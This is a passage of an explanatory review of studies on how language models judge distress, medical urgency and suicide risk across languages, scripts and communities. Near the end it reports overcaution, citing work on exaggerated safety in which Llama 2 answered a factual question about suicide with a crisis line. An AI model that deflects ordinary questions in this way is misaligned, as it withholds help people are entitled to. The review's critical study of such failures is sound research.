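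Aquilina and colleagues also tested whether the open-weight models would do better with information about the community. One version of the prompt named the forum and told the model to judge as a member of it. Another added example posts that members had already labelled. The researchers did not try these prompts with GPT-5, Gemini or Claude.

With the name and the examples, the models overestimated less in all six communities but underestimated more. Total error fell by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in five communities. It rose in the men's forum, where overestimates fell from 27% to 24% but underestimates rose from 12% to 18%. In the women's forum, underestimates rose from 8% to 17%. The smaller models improved most on a score that weights the three levels equally, and the largest barely improved.

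The extra information led Qwen3 to miss the distress in one veteran's post. He felt guilty about receiving a full disability rating without having seen combat, and he mentioned "icky thoughts". Veterans rated his distress as mild. Without the community's name, Qwen3 treated the phrase as a hint of suicidal thoughts and gave the highest rating. With the name and the examples, it likened the post to a routine question about benefits and rated the distress as none. The model needed to weigh the guilt and the worrying phrase together, but the examples led it to disregard both.

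The prompts therefore seem mainly to have lowered the ratings. That helps when a model's ratings are too high, but it would probably have made Claude Opus 4's ratings less accurate. A developer who adds the user's community to a prompt needs to check severe cases separately, since total error can fall even when the model misses more of them.

### What tests in other languages add

Raihan and colleagues tested models in six languages, but their results cannot show whether models rate distress too high or too low, because the models gave only yes-or-no answers and each score combined missed cases with false alarms.

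The drop in scores after translation into English and back is also weak evidence of how much translation harms a model's judgment. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost the same amount on every dataset (0.06 with step-by-step prompting), and GPT-4o's loss was also uniform, but the quality of the translations varied widely. Portuguese scored 69.9 out of 100 and Spanish 6.3 on a measure of how many words and phrases survived the round trip. If translation caused the loss, it should have been much larger in Spanish. Raihan and colleagues say that it was, but their scores show the same loss in both languages.

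*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports that translating transcripts of Levantine Arabic calls into English first did not make models worse at sorting them by risk. The paper suggests that the models' greater exposure to English made up for whatever the translation lost. The models were also worse at recognising milder suicidal thoughts than high risk.

*Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) avoided the problem of where a model draws the lines between severity levels by asking models which of two generated dialogues showed more severe depression. A model that rated everything one level lower in Mandarin would still choose correctly, so any loss of accuracy must have another cause. GPT-4o-mini was right 95.5% of the time in English, 92.4% in Bengali, 87.9% in Hindi and 86.4% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.1% of the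 time in English but only 45.5% in Bengali, which is no better than guessing.

These results suggest that models can lose some ability to tell severe from mild distress when the language changes, in addition to any overall shift in their ratings. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of just 66 pairs per language, which would make the gap between English and Mandarin for GPT-4o-mini six pairs. The dialogues were also generated separately in each language, and the Mandarin ones may have shown the difference in severity less clearly.

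### Urgency after translation

Ticona and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios*, seem to have found the opposite of Xu and Hu. They used a chatbot to write 100 English descriptions of natural disasters and similar emergencies, translated them into 29 languages with a small translation model, and asked Llama 3.2 to rate the urgency of each on a six-level scale. Of the scenarios the model rated "Medium" in English, 51.5% rose to "High" after translation.

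Overall, though, 46 scenarios were rated lower after translation, 37 stayed at the same level and only 17 were rated higher. The percentages correspond to 33 scenarios rated "Medium" in English, 36 rated "High" and 31 rated "Critical". The 17 that rose were all "Medium" in English, while those that fell were 15 of the "High" scenarios and all 31 of the "Critical" ones.

The way the researchers combined the languages could produce much of this pattern. For each scenario, they averaged the model's ratings across 13 languages other than English and rounded the result. Averages rarely reach the end of a scale. A scenario would stay "Critical" only if the model gave it the top rating in most of the languages. A model that answered almost at random would produce averages near the middle.

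Llama's ratings of individual scenarios were erratic. It rated a major gas leak in a residential area "Critical" in English and Indonesian, "High" in Spanish, "Medium" in Chinese, "Low" in Marathi and "Not Urgent" in Amharic. It rated a tornado that had devastated a city centre "Critical" in English and Marathi but "Low" in Spanish. The Spanish rating was therefore one level below the English for the gas leak and three levels below for the tornado, a difference that no consistent attitude to urgency in Spanish would explain.

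This version of Llama was tiny, with one billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), and its developer, Meta, officially supports it in only eight languages. In 16 of the 30 languages tested, it failed to give a valid answer for at least a fifth of the scenarios. The translations were also often poor.

Ticona and Anastasopoulos also report that human raters were much more consistent across languages than the model. However, the paper's text and figure disagree about which results belong to the humans and which to the model, and neither set shows most scenarios keeping the same level after translation. The study is a good reason not to let a very small model sort emergency messages in languages it has barely learned, but it is weak evidence about how a leading chatbot would rate a person's distress.

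### A pull toward the middle of the scale

The models in these studies often rated mild cases too high and severe cases too low. Avoiding the ends of the scale could cause both errors. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) found this tendency when GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet scored clock drawings, which doctors use to screen for dementia. On a scale from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate), the models tended to give the worst drawings a 1 and the best a 4. Showing GPT-5 thirty scored examples, five for each level, did not eliminate this tendency, nor did removing the medical terms from the prompt.

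If models treat distress in the same way, a simple formula can combine the pull toward the middle with an effect of language:

R = m + k(S − m) + L

Here S is the true severity and R is the model's rating, both from 0 (minimal) to 3 (severe). The model pulls its ratings toward m, and k is the share of the distance from m that remains in the rating, so k = 1 means no pull. L is the amount by which a language shifts every rating up or down.

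With invented values of m = 2, k = 0.6 and, for English, L = 0, the model rates a minimal post 0.8 and a severe post 2.6. If the four levels are equally common, its ratings are 0.2 too high on average. If L is −0.1 in Chinese, the two ratings fall to 0.7 and 2.5, so the model overestimates the minimal post by less and underestimates the severe one by more. GPT-4o's ratings in Xu and Hu's experiment changed in much this way. Under this account, a model can overestimate distress in general and still underestimate more posts in Chinese than in English.

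Ordinary mistakes can look like a bias toward the middle of the scale. A model can't rate a post below the lowest level or above the highest, so every error at the bottom is an overestimate and every error at the top is an underestimate. Errors in the reference labels have the same effect. If annotators wrongly label a severe post as minimal, a model that rates it correctly appears to overestimate it.

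A better test of whether a reader avoids the extremes is how often they use the middle level. A reader who avoids the extremes will use it too often, whereas random mistakes in both directions largely cancel out and leave each level about as common as before. In Aquilina and colleagues' study, the communities and the outsiders each called 37% of the posts mild, the middle level, so the outsiders didn't favor the middle, although they often disagreed with members.

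GPT-5 did tend toward the mild rating, and more reasoning seems to have strengthened that tendency. If nearly all its errors were by one level, the published error rates imply that it called 53% of the posts mild with minimal reasoning and 57% with more. It underestimated 39% of the posts in the top category with minimal reasoning and 47% with more.

The same calculation gives different results for the other two leading models. Gemini 2.5 Pro must have put at least 48% of the posts in the top category, compared with the communities' 40%, so its ratings were too high overall. Claude Opus 4 put only about 23% there and underestimated the distress in about half of the posts that belonged there. It also used "none" more often than the communities did, so its main error was to rate distress too low, though it used "mild" somewhat too often as well. The open-weight models rated so many of the top-category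 posts correctly that their errors also look like a tendency to rate distress too high.

The formula only partly explains the effect of language. It treats Chinese as lowering all ratings equally, but ratings fell most for moderate and severe posts, and Qwen3 overestimated at least as many posts in Chinese as in English. The altered definition of "severe" would explain this unevenness at least as well as a general shift would. Researchers would need to publish how often each model gave each rating at each true severity level in both languages to distinguish between these explanations.

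Such results may change when a model is updated. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade school essays and compared five pairs of older and newer versions. In all five pairs, the newer version was harsher or more lenient than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Regrading a fixed set of 20 essays detected four of the five changes. A developer could do the same for distress by keeping a small set of posts in each language, labeled by clinicians who speak it, and having the model rate them again whenever it changes. Checking the model's replies would also be wise, since its advice may differ between languages even when its ratings agree.

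## Does a correct reading lead to the same medical advice?

A model can understand two patients equally well and still advise only one of them to go to hospital. *Triage* means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) tested whether a patient's language changes the triage advice Gemini 3.5 Flash gives when the symptoms stay the same. Google released that model in May 2026 and has since released newer versions.

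### The same headache in six languages

Wong's imaginary patient is 38 and has had a headache for two weeks that painkillers don't relieve, along with blurred vision, nausea most mornings and occasional spots before the eyes. These symptoms can come from raised pressure inside the skull, which may mean a tumour. Wong wrote the message by hand in six languages so that it would sound natural in each. Gemini answered each version 30 times, and each time it had to rate the severity from 1 to 10 and choose between the emergency room, a doctor's appointment and self-care. Wong then repeated the test with an added sentence, in the language of the message, telling the model to assume the patient was in the United States.

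| Language | Average severity | Emergency room, no location | Emergency room, US location |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.7 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Arabic | 8.0 | 30.0% | 90.0% |
| Chinese | 8.0 | 20.0% | 96.7% |
| Spanish | 7.8 | 13.3% | 70.0% |
| Hindi | 8.0 | 0% | 73.3% |
| Japanese | 8.0 | 0% | 46.7% |

The severity ratings hardly differ between languages, and English has the lowest rating even though it ties for the highest rate of emergency advice. The gap between the highest rate, 30%, and the lowest, 0%, is too large to attribute to chance. The Chinese and Spanish rates fall in between, and 30 runs are too few to distinguish them from either extreme.

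Wong's explanation is that Gemini infers the patient's country from the language and then follows that country's medical habits. Japanese patients usually go to a clinic first, while American doctors are quicker to send people to the emergency room, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Gemini never mentioned a location when it explained its advice.

The US location had little effect in English, as one would expect if the model already assumed that English speakers were American. Wong also told Gemini that the English-speaking patient was in Tokyo or Mumbai. Emergency advice fell from 30% to 6.7% for Tokyo and to zero for Mumbai. The description of the symptoms was identical, so translation can't explain the drop. The Tokyo result is less certain than the Mumbai one because it compares two runs out of 30 with nine out of 30.

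Finally, Wong had Gemini translate the Japanese message into English and then give advice based on the translation. It recommended the emergency room in 36.7% of runs, close to the original English rate. Gemini had evidently read the Japanese accurately enough to translate everything that mattered.

### What the location does not explain

Stating a US location spread the rates for the six languages further apart. They covered 30 percentage points without a location and 57 with one, from 40.0% in English to 96.7% in Chinese. If language were only a clue to the country, naming the country should have brought the rates closer together. Perhaps Gemini gave the stated location more weight when it conflicted with what the language suggested, or perhaps it responded as if a Chinese speaker in America had no regular doctor. Wong tested neither idea. Arabic is also hard to explain if language is only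 a clue to the country, because its rate matched the English one even though people speak it in many countries with very different health systems.

The severity ratings are also a weak check on whether Gemini assessed the danger equally in every language. Its ratings averaged exactly 8.0 in four languages, which suggests that it answered 8 almost every time, and a measure that coarse could hide differences in the likelihood it assigned to a tumour. Wong collected a separate urgency rating (emergency, urgent or routine) but did not report it. A difference in decision threshold still seems the most likely cause, since Gemini described the same suspected problem and the same need for a brain scan in all six languages.

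We can't assume that models understand every language equally well. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (2026) reports that the language of a prompt changed the quality of models' diagnostic reasoning and the accuracy of their diagnoses. Of the models tested, only OpenAI's o3 had no gap in its overall score between languages.

### When should advice follow local practice?

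Some medical advice should differ between countries. In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) looked at how well HealthBench would work in Japan. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of 5,000 medical conversations, with criteria written by doctors for grading a model's replies. They found that 82.1% of the conversations suited Japan unchanged, but only 39.1% of the grading criteria did. These figures are rough because the judgments came from Gemini 2.5 Flash rather than Japanese doctors. Still, they suggest that patients in different countries ask much the same questions but often need somewhat different answers.

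Professionals disagree about whether a medical answer should stay the same in every language or adapt to the culture of the language. Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026) put this question to 348 people in Germany, Spain and the United States in *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions*. At least three quarters of the anthropologists in each country preferred adaptation, compared with 35% of medical professionals in Germany, 47% in Spain and 57% in the United States. Researchers in language technology were also divided. Bui and colleagues found no study of which approach leaves patients better off.

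Their question gave doctors no way to say that advice should follow the patient's *location*, which may be the most sensible answer. The option to adapt tied the advice to the *language* of the question. As Bui and colleagues themselves point out, a question in Spanish may come from a doctor in Madrid, a health worker in rural Oaxaca or a patient in Buenos Aires.

Where Wong's patient should go can reasonably depend on local practice, but how long the patient can wait depends on it much less. A clinic that scans the brain the same day may be as good as an emergency room, but an appointment in three weeks would be dangerous in any country. One of Wong's three options covered both the clinic and the late appointment, so the 0% for Japanese doesn't mean that Gemini told anyone to wait.

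It is also unclear whether Gemini follows real practice or a stereotype. Wong says the Hindi result matches a "conservative" approach to triage in India, but gives no evidence of what Indian doctors would tell this patient. If the training text mostly reflects a shortage of emergency care, the model may give advice suited to that shortage to someone who lives beside a large hospital.

Migrants and travellers could be harmed most. A Hindi speaker in San Francisco gets advice meant for India, while an English-speaking tourist in Tokyo gets advice meant for America. The same problem affects the older Mandarin speakers in American clinics whose "tired hearts" are easily mistranslated. Wong sensibly recommends stating the patient's location or asking for it, but this wouldn't make the advice equal. With a US location stated, Gemini still sent the Chinese speaker to the emergency room about twice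 as often as the Japanese speaker.

### One model, one case and no doctors

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, described the same symptoms in English to three models. When the message gave the patient's age as 38 but not their sex, Gemini 3.5 Flash advised going to the emergency room in 16.7% of runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini advised it in every run. The choice of model made a far bigger difference than language did in the original experiment. Nobody knows whether Claude's or GPT's advice would have changed in Hindi.

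The patient's sex also affected the advice. Gemini sent 33.3% of 38-year-old men to the emergency room and none of the women of that age. For the women, its diagnosis was idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a rise in pressure in the skull with no known cause that mainly affects women of childbearing age and that doctors often manage outside hospital. Hindi, Spanish and Arabic grammar can reveal a speaker's sex, so this might explain part of the difference between languages. It wouldn't explain the fall when Wong placed the English-speaking patient in Mumbai.

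Without doctors' advice for comparison, we can't tell which advice was right. Wong's two papers differ on the case. The language study describes the symptoms as ambiguous, with possible causes ranging from a tension headache to raised pressure in the skull. According to the gender study, they need urgent investigation whatever the cause. If the gender study is right, the 30% in English may be as much of a problem as the 0% in Japanese.

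Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, compared models with doctors, but only in English. They rewrote medical cases to sound more emotional or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender, and asked whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit or needed tests. GPT-4o matched the doctors' majority view on 91.7% of the original cases, slightly more than individual doctors did (90.5%). GPT-4o's accuracy fell by ten percentage points when the patient's language was more colourful.

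A rewrite may accidentally change the medical facts, so the researchers also looked only at cases where the doctors' majority recommendation had stayed the same. Across all the rewrites, the doctors' accuracy on these cases rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 and the smaller Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13.0. Selecting cases this way favors the doctors, but it doesn't explain why Qwen's accuracy fell so much more than GPT-4o's. These models are old by now, but if newer ones share the weakness, people from communities where patients describe pain more dramatically, or more hesitantly, could get different advice for the same illness.

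The answer format may matter too. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) cites the team's earlier test of an asthma emergency. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models gave the right advice in 0–24% of runs when they had to pick a letter, but in every run when they could answer freely. Two Claude models did no worse when they had to pick a letter. Wong's format was less restrictive than a single letter and was the same for every language, so it can't have produced the differences between languages by itself. But the advice might have differed less if the answers had been free-form.

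### Hindi in Latin letters

Wong's patient wrote Hindi in its own script, but many Indian users write it in Roman letters. *Script Gap* (Khullar, Desai and colleagues, 2025) studied real WhatsApp messages to an Indian organisation that advises pregnant women and new mothers. The sample contained 3,153 messages in English, Nepali and five Indian languages. Of the 860 Hindi messages, 702 were romanized, as were 383 of the 523 Telugu messages.

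Annotators gave each message one of three labels:

- *Emergency* covers anything that might plausibly be a symptom needing urgent care, even if the writer gives few details.
- *Non-emergency* covers concerns that clearly can wait, such as questions about diet or a baby's sleep.
- *Insufficient information* is for messages too vague to judge, such as one that says only that the writer is a blood pressure patient.

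Medical experts helped write the guidelines, and annotators who independently labelled 200 of the messages agreed on 87.5% of them. The table shows the average results of GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-80B. The developers of all four have released newer models.

| Correct label | Model's label | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | Emergency | 66.8% | 65.4% |
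| Emergency | Non-emergency | 21.2% | 15.3% |
| Emergency | Insufficient information | 11.9% | 19.4% |
| Non-emergency | Non-emergency | 83.4% | 67.4% |
| Non-emergency | Emergency | 3.8% | 7.4% |
| Non-emergency | Insufficient information | 12.8% | 25.2% |

Romanized text mostly worsened the models' handling of harmless messages. The models identified almost as many emergencies as in the native script, but labelled twice as many ordinary questions too vague. They also labelled fewer romanized emergencies harmless. For a woman who is bleeding, "please tell me more" is a better reply than "this can wait", if someone follows up quickly. It is more worrying that the models missed about a third of emergencies in either script.

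People who type in Latin letters may differ from those who don't, and may write vaguer messages. To control for this, Khullar and colleagues had GPT-4o produce 453 HealthBench prompts about emergencies in both scripts. They scored the models by weighted F1, a measure out of 100 that falls with both missed cases and false alarms and gives more weight to common labels. The models scored 5.4 points lower on average on romanized text, so the script affected their scores even when the content was the same.

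Converting romanized messages to native script removed most of the gap in scores. On the real messages, Qwen3-80B scored 78.2 in native script and 70.5 in romanized text. When GPT-4o first converted the romanized messages to native script, Qwen's score rose to 78.0. Translating them into English instead raised it to 77.1.

Khullar and colleagues estimate that the gap could cause nearly two million extra errors at this one organisation. They applied an average penalty of 8.6% to the romanized share of the 41 million people it has reached since 2014. Most of those people may never send a message to a language model, so the estimate is weak evidence of actual harm.

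### Misunderstood or mislabelled?

A user asked in romanized Hindi what she should and shouldn't do in the eighth month of pregnancy. GPT-4o correctly described the message as a general inquiry that mentioned no symptoms. That makes it a non-emergency, but GPT-4o then labelled it "insufficient information".

To find out how common such cases were, Khullar and colleagues had Qwen3-32B write out its reasoning. GPT-5.1 then judged whether the reasoning showed that Qwen had understood the message, whatever label it chose. GPT-5.1's judgments matched a human's about 86% of the time. The table shows how often Qwen had understood the writer when it made an error on a romanized message.

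| Language | Real messages | HealthBench prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 72.6% | 91.8% |
| Punjabi | 46.6% | 82.0% |
| Marathi | 38.7% | 66.5% |
| Nepali | 34.4% | 61.5% |
| Telugu | 26.1% | 30.9% |
| Kannada | 19.4% | 30.5% |

On real messages in the six languages, Qwen interpreted the message correctly but gave it the wrong label in roughly 300 of its 657 errors, or 45%. Misreading the text was the more common problem overall, especially in Kannada and Telugu. Hindi was the only language in which most errors were mislabelling.

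These shares describe all of Qwen's errors on romanized text, including those it would also have made in native script. To isolate the effect of script, the researchers used only the HealthBench prompts that Qwen had understood in both versions, excluding the hardest ones. On these prompts, Qwen scored 74.8 in native script, about the same as in English, and 70.9 in romanized text. This gap of roughly four points is the study's best evidence that a model can understand a message and still label it less accurately because of its script.

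The effect varied widely by language. Qwen lost 11.2 points in Kannada and 8.9 in Marathi, but only 2.0 in Hindi, and it gained 0.8 in Punjabi. Most of the Hindi mislabelling therefore seems to have little to do with the script. The judge accepted a reading as adequate if it captured the main complaint, even if it missed smaller details, so poor understanding may still explain some of the remaining gap.

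One of the paper's examples is hard to explain that way. A patient has stomach pain and a fever three days after colon surgery, and doctors classed the case as an emergency. When the message was in romanized Hindi, Qwen's output listed the surgery, pain and fever as red flags and mentioned infection and internal bleeding, but then classed the case as an emergency only under certain conditions.

### A second look at unclear messages

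Khullar and colleagues used the pattern of errors to design a remedy, which they call *uncertainty-based selective routing*. The model labels every message once, and the system accepts "emergency" and "non-emergency" as final. If the label is "insufficient information", the model rewrites the message in clean native script, reasons step by step and labels it again.

GPT-4o's score on romanized messages rose from 75.9 to 82.5, and the share of emergencies it caught rose from 64.3% to 69.3%. Qwen3-80B's score rose from 70.5 to 76.4, and the share it caught rose from 63.9% to 71.5%. Only 24% of messages needed a second look with GPT-4o, and 16% with Qwen3-80B.

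Giving every message the longer treatment reduced the share of romanized emergencies that GPT-4o caught from 64.3% on its first pass to 51.7%. The researchers suggest that models spot emergencies best when they respond directly to the original text.

The remedy works partly because the models overused one label. Only 2.4% of the real messages were truly too vague to judge, so reconsidering the models' "insufficient information" answers could turn few correct answers into wrong ones. A service that receives many vague messages would probably gain less. Routing also can't catch an emergency that the model has already labeled harmless, because the system doesn't recheck those messages.

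### Recognising danger without acting on it

Wong's and Khullar's studies support each other because they have different weaknesses. Wong found a large effect, but in a single invented case, and the only evidence that Gemini interpreted it correctly was a severity score. Khullar and colleagues found a much smaller effect, but they used hundreds of prompts and checked the model's reasoning. Together, the studies make a good case that a model can interpret a message correctly and still give advice that doesn't match that interpretation, so it may still need correcting. Neither study tested reports of emotional distress, so it is unknown whether a model that correctly interpreted "tired heart" would give different advice in Mandarin and English.

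Even within English, a correct reading does not always lead to the right advice. Researchers at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, soon after its launch in January 2026. DHInsights reports that the service identified signs of early respiratory failure in one patient and explained the danger, but advised the patient to wait. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the cases that doctors agreed were emergencies.

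Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. The classifier could rank a hazardous case above a harmless one 98.2% of the time, but the model's replies flagged only 65 of 144 hazards. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first measures ranking and the second counts hazards flagged. The classifier also learned from doctors' labels, so it may have found information that the model itself never used.

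Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, come closest to showing where such advice goes wrong. They reused the Mount Sinai cases and asked newer models, in separate conversations, for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and for their advice. Comparing the two let the researchers work out how high the probability had to be before a model advised emergency care, and from that, how heavily it weighted a missed emergency relative to a needless visit. That ratio varied widely between models, and even between settings of the same model.

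GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and the small GPT-5-mini all ranked the cases by danger very well. When GPT-5-mini was told that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as a needless visit, it caught many more emergencies without recommending more needless visits. A lower threshold alone would normally cause more false alarms, so without that instruction the model must also have made poor use of its own estimates of danger. This evidence is limited because the 64 emergencies in the main analysis were variations on about four cases.

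Yamin and colleagues did not compare languages, but their method would suit Wong's experiment. Researchers would ask Gemini, in Hindi and in English, for the probability of a dangerous condition rather than the probability of needing an emergency room, because that need depends partly on what other care is nearby. If the threshold turned out to be the cause of the difference in advice, telling the model how harmful a missed emergency is might correct it.

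## How do models read indirect and exaggerated talk of death?

A teenager who types "I'm dying of embarrassment" probably wants sympathy or a laugh. Spanish speakers also say they are dying of shame (*me muero de vergüenza*), and Mandarin speakers say a joke has laughed them to death (*xiào sǐ wǒ le*). A Lebanese grandmother may greet a child with *to'oborni*, "may you bury me", meaning she loves the child too much to outlive them. A model that took these phrases literally would offer a crisis line to people who were embarrassed, amused or affectionate.

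A model can also make the opposite error and miss a wish to die because the speaker puts it mildly. *Death and the Oldest Old* quotes very old people who said they were "ready to go" or "only in the way". A model could easily mistake the first for tiredness and the second for good manners. *What a wish to die can mean* lists nine meanings that terminally ill cancer patients gave to such a wish. They included sparing others the burden of caring for them, which sounds like duty, and letting a process that was already ending their life take its course, which sounds like resignation. According to *Understanding death wishes in later life*, several Buddhist traditions also encourage people to let go rather than try to control how they die. A Buddhist widow who says she is ready to let go may be expressing faith, depression, or both.

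A calm phrase can hide serious problems. Dutch speakers use "completed life" for older people who feel they have lived long enough. *Prevalence and characteristics of older adults with a persistent death wish* found that among people who had a persistent wish to die but were not severely ill, many reported considerable health problems, and 18.7% had wished to die all their lives.

Searching for words about death can miss people who talk about it indirectly. *Lexicography Saves Lives (LSL)* (2024) points out that the English "kick the bucket" becomes "put down the wooden clogs" in Danish and "put up the horseshoes" in Turkish, so a translated list of words for death would miss all three. Some people express suicidal distress through the body instead, which *You wished the ground would open and swallow you up*, a study of suicide prevention among Asian American and Pacific Islander veterans,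 calls "hidden suicidal ideation". English speakers use the sentence in the study's title to exaggerate their embarrassment at forgetting someone's name, but in the study it describes shame so severe that it matters for suicide prevention.

### Why intent is harder to infer than mood

The tone of a message is some evidence of the writer's mood, but intent depends on things the message may leave out, such as whether the writer has a plan, when they mean to act and whom they are addressing. For example, "I can't do this any more" could be about a job, a marriage or staying alive.

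*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) labels a message as suicidal only if the user explicitly expresses a present or future intention, desire or plan. Its rules exclude "I died laughing", past intentions, song lyrics, and documents addressed to somebody else. A reader needs context to apply these exclusions, because a lyric pasted without its title looks just like a confession. The rules also leave out veiled wishes to die, as those for CRADLE Bench did.

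Clinicians often use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which has five steps:

1. The person wishes to be dead.
2. They have thoughts of suicide, but nothing specific.
3. They have thought about a method.
4. They have some intention of acting.
5. They have a specific plan and intend to carry it out.

Someone can be deeply depressed without being on any of these steps, and someone on the fifth step may write calmly. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, GPT-4o mini did not clearly distinguish suicidal language from general distress until the researchers added eight labelled examples to its instructions.

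The base rate of death wishes also varies between countries. *Lifelong versus not lifelong death wishes in older adults without severe illness* cites surveys in which 6% of Europeans aged 65 and over reported a death wish, with national figures from 3% to 27%. Some of that range may come from differences in how people understood the question.

Even the speaker may be unsure whether they want to die. *Questioning the value of present life* describes older people who had expressed a wish to die when they joined the study. At the interview they all denied having one, yet said that not waking up in the morning would be an ideal way to die. Many people don't mention suicidal thoughts at all. *Detecting Early and Implicit Suicidal Ideation via Longitudinal and Information Environment Signals* (2025) cites an estimate that only 46.3% of people who have such thoughts disclose them.

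### Helpline calls in Arabic and English

*Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls*, from September 2026, tested models on transcripts of 383 calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention helpline. Operators had assessed each caller on the Columbia scale. The researchers labeled a caller "at-risk" if either of the scale's two lower steps applied and "high-risk" if any of the three upper steps did.

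The researchers gave the Arabic transcripts to AceGPT, a model built for Arabic, and English translations to Meta's Llama 3.3. Both are older open-weight models. They tested each model as it was, then trained it on about 80% of the calls and tested it on the rest.

| Model and language | At-risk calls found (of 39) | False alarms (of 36) | High-risk calls found (of 18) | False alarms (of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
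| AceGPT, Arabic, before training | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AceGPT, Arabic, after training | 29 | 10 | 12 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3, English, before training | 15 | 8 | 11 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3, English, after training | 30 | 9 | 16 | 6 |

AceGPT was built for Arabic, but evidently that was not enough for it to recognise suicidal callers. Before training, it answered "no" to every high-risk question, so an operator who relied on it would have thought nobody was in serious danger.

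After training, both models were better at recognising high-risk callers than at-risk ones. The counts in the table imply a sensitivity (d′) of 1.9 for AceGPT and 2.3 for Llama on the high-risk question, but only 1.2 and 1.4 on the at-risk question. The researchers' explanation is that people talk about a plan directly, whereas a vaguer wish to die sounds much like the general distress common in helpline calls.

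This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. One call is enough to change the share of high-risk callers identified by more than five percentage points, and three of the five language models tested on Arabic showed the opposite pattern in their overall scores. The at-risk group also includes severe cases, because callers with a suicide plan usually also wish to be dead, which puts them in both groups.

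A chatbot's task is harder in one respect, because it has no answer to a direct question about suicide plans unless it asks. The operators asked about suicide during the calls, so a transcript may contain the caller's answer.

### Chinese group chats

In *SuiChat-CN*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 258,228 messages from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups about suicide. They searched for words that might signal risk and grouped each match with the messages around it, which produced 13,312 chat segments averaging 19 messages.

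Two of their examples show both errors. One user wrote about dying and suicide, but a friend's reply made clear that she had just lost a game, and experts judged the risk low. Another wrote only of wanting to "leave", but had also been saying that life was meaningless, and experts judged the risk high.

Wang and colleagues report that 37.6% of the high-risk segments contained only indirect signals, and that indirect signals appeared 2.3 times as often as explicit ones. Both figures depend on the word list used in the analysis, which had 390 indirect expressions and only 52 explicit ones, although the full list contained more explicit than indirect expressions. With more explicit expressions in the analysis, fewer segments would probably have counted as containing only indirect signals.

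The researchers also tested how much models need the surrounding conversation. Given a few labelled examples, more than 40 models sorted segments into six categories, from harmless to encouraging suicide. The models then repeated the task with only the suspicious message. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score out of 100 fell from 76.4 to 73.4, and GPT-5's fell from 72.0 to 69.2. Kimi K2's score barely changed, and GLM-5.1's rose by about a point.

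These losses are surprisingly small for a study that concludes that context is essential. One reason may be that every message came from a group about suicide, so a model that assumed suicide risk by default would often be right. Another is that the researchers discarded segments whose label remained in dispute, which are probably the ones where context matters most. In a batch of 11,189 segments labelled by a vote of 17 models, they excluded 36% for lack of consensus.

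Another test supports the researchers' view better. Models that saw only the first 30% of a chat recognised most harmless segments but few of those about suicide attempts, which became much easier to recognise near the end. A system that judges users by their first message may therefore be quite good at dismissing harmless talk but miss the most serious cases.

False alarms remained common for some models. Wang and colleagues give results by category for six models, which correctly labelled between 73% (DeepSeek-V3) and 92% (GLM-5.1) of the harmless segments. Every segment contained a suspicious word, so the other 8% to 27% is roughly how often such a word led a model to the wrong label.

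### A story from Taiwan

Some signals of suicide risk depend on cultural knowledge that isn't in the conversation. In *Large language models may struggle to detect culturally embedded filicide-suicide risks*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six models a very short Taiwanese story narrated by a six-year-old girl. The family is tense, and a detail that Taiwanese readers associate with suicide suggests that the mother may mean to kill herself and her child.

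All six models recognised the domestic violence. OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Sonar Large also recognised the risk of suicide, but GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Gemma-2-2b mistook the mother's withdrawal for a purely psychological reaction. None of the six correctly interpreted the cultural background to her decision to spare her daughter.

One story is weak evidence about any model, and newer versions have replaced the leading models tested. Chen and colleagues also did not include a harmless version of the story, in which the same detail meant nothing sinister, so a model that flagged possible suicide in every story about an unhappy family would have passed.

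In more recent tests, models still have more difficulty with subtle risk than with obvious risk. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes a May 2026 test by the company Mpathic, based on 300 role plays designed by clinicians. The six chatbots mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk appeared subtly or built up over a long conversation. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 versions of models released between May 2024 and July 2026. The newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis, but they still helped with creative writing when details suggested that it might be about the user's own suicide.

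### False alarms on harmless speech

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether models mistake phrases like "I'm dying of embarrassment" for danger more often in some languages than in others. Older models did raise false alarms in English. *Mitigating Exaggerated Safety in Large Language Models* (2024) reports several models' answers to the question "What is suicide?" Phi-3 gave a definition, while Llama 2 gave a crisis line number.

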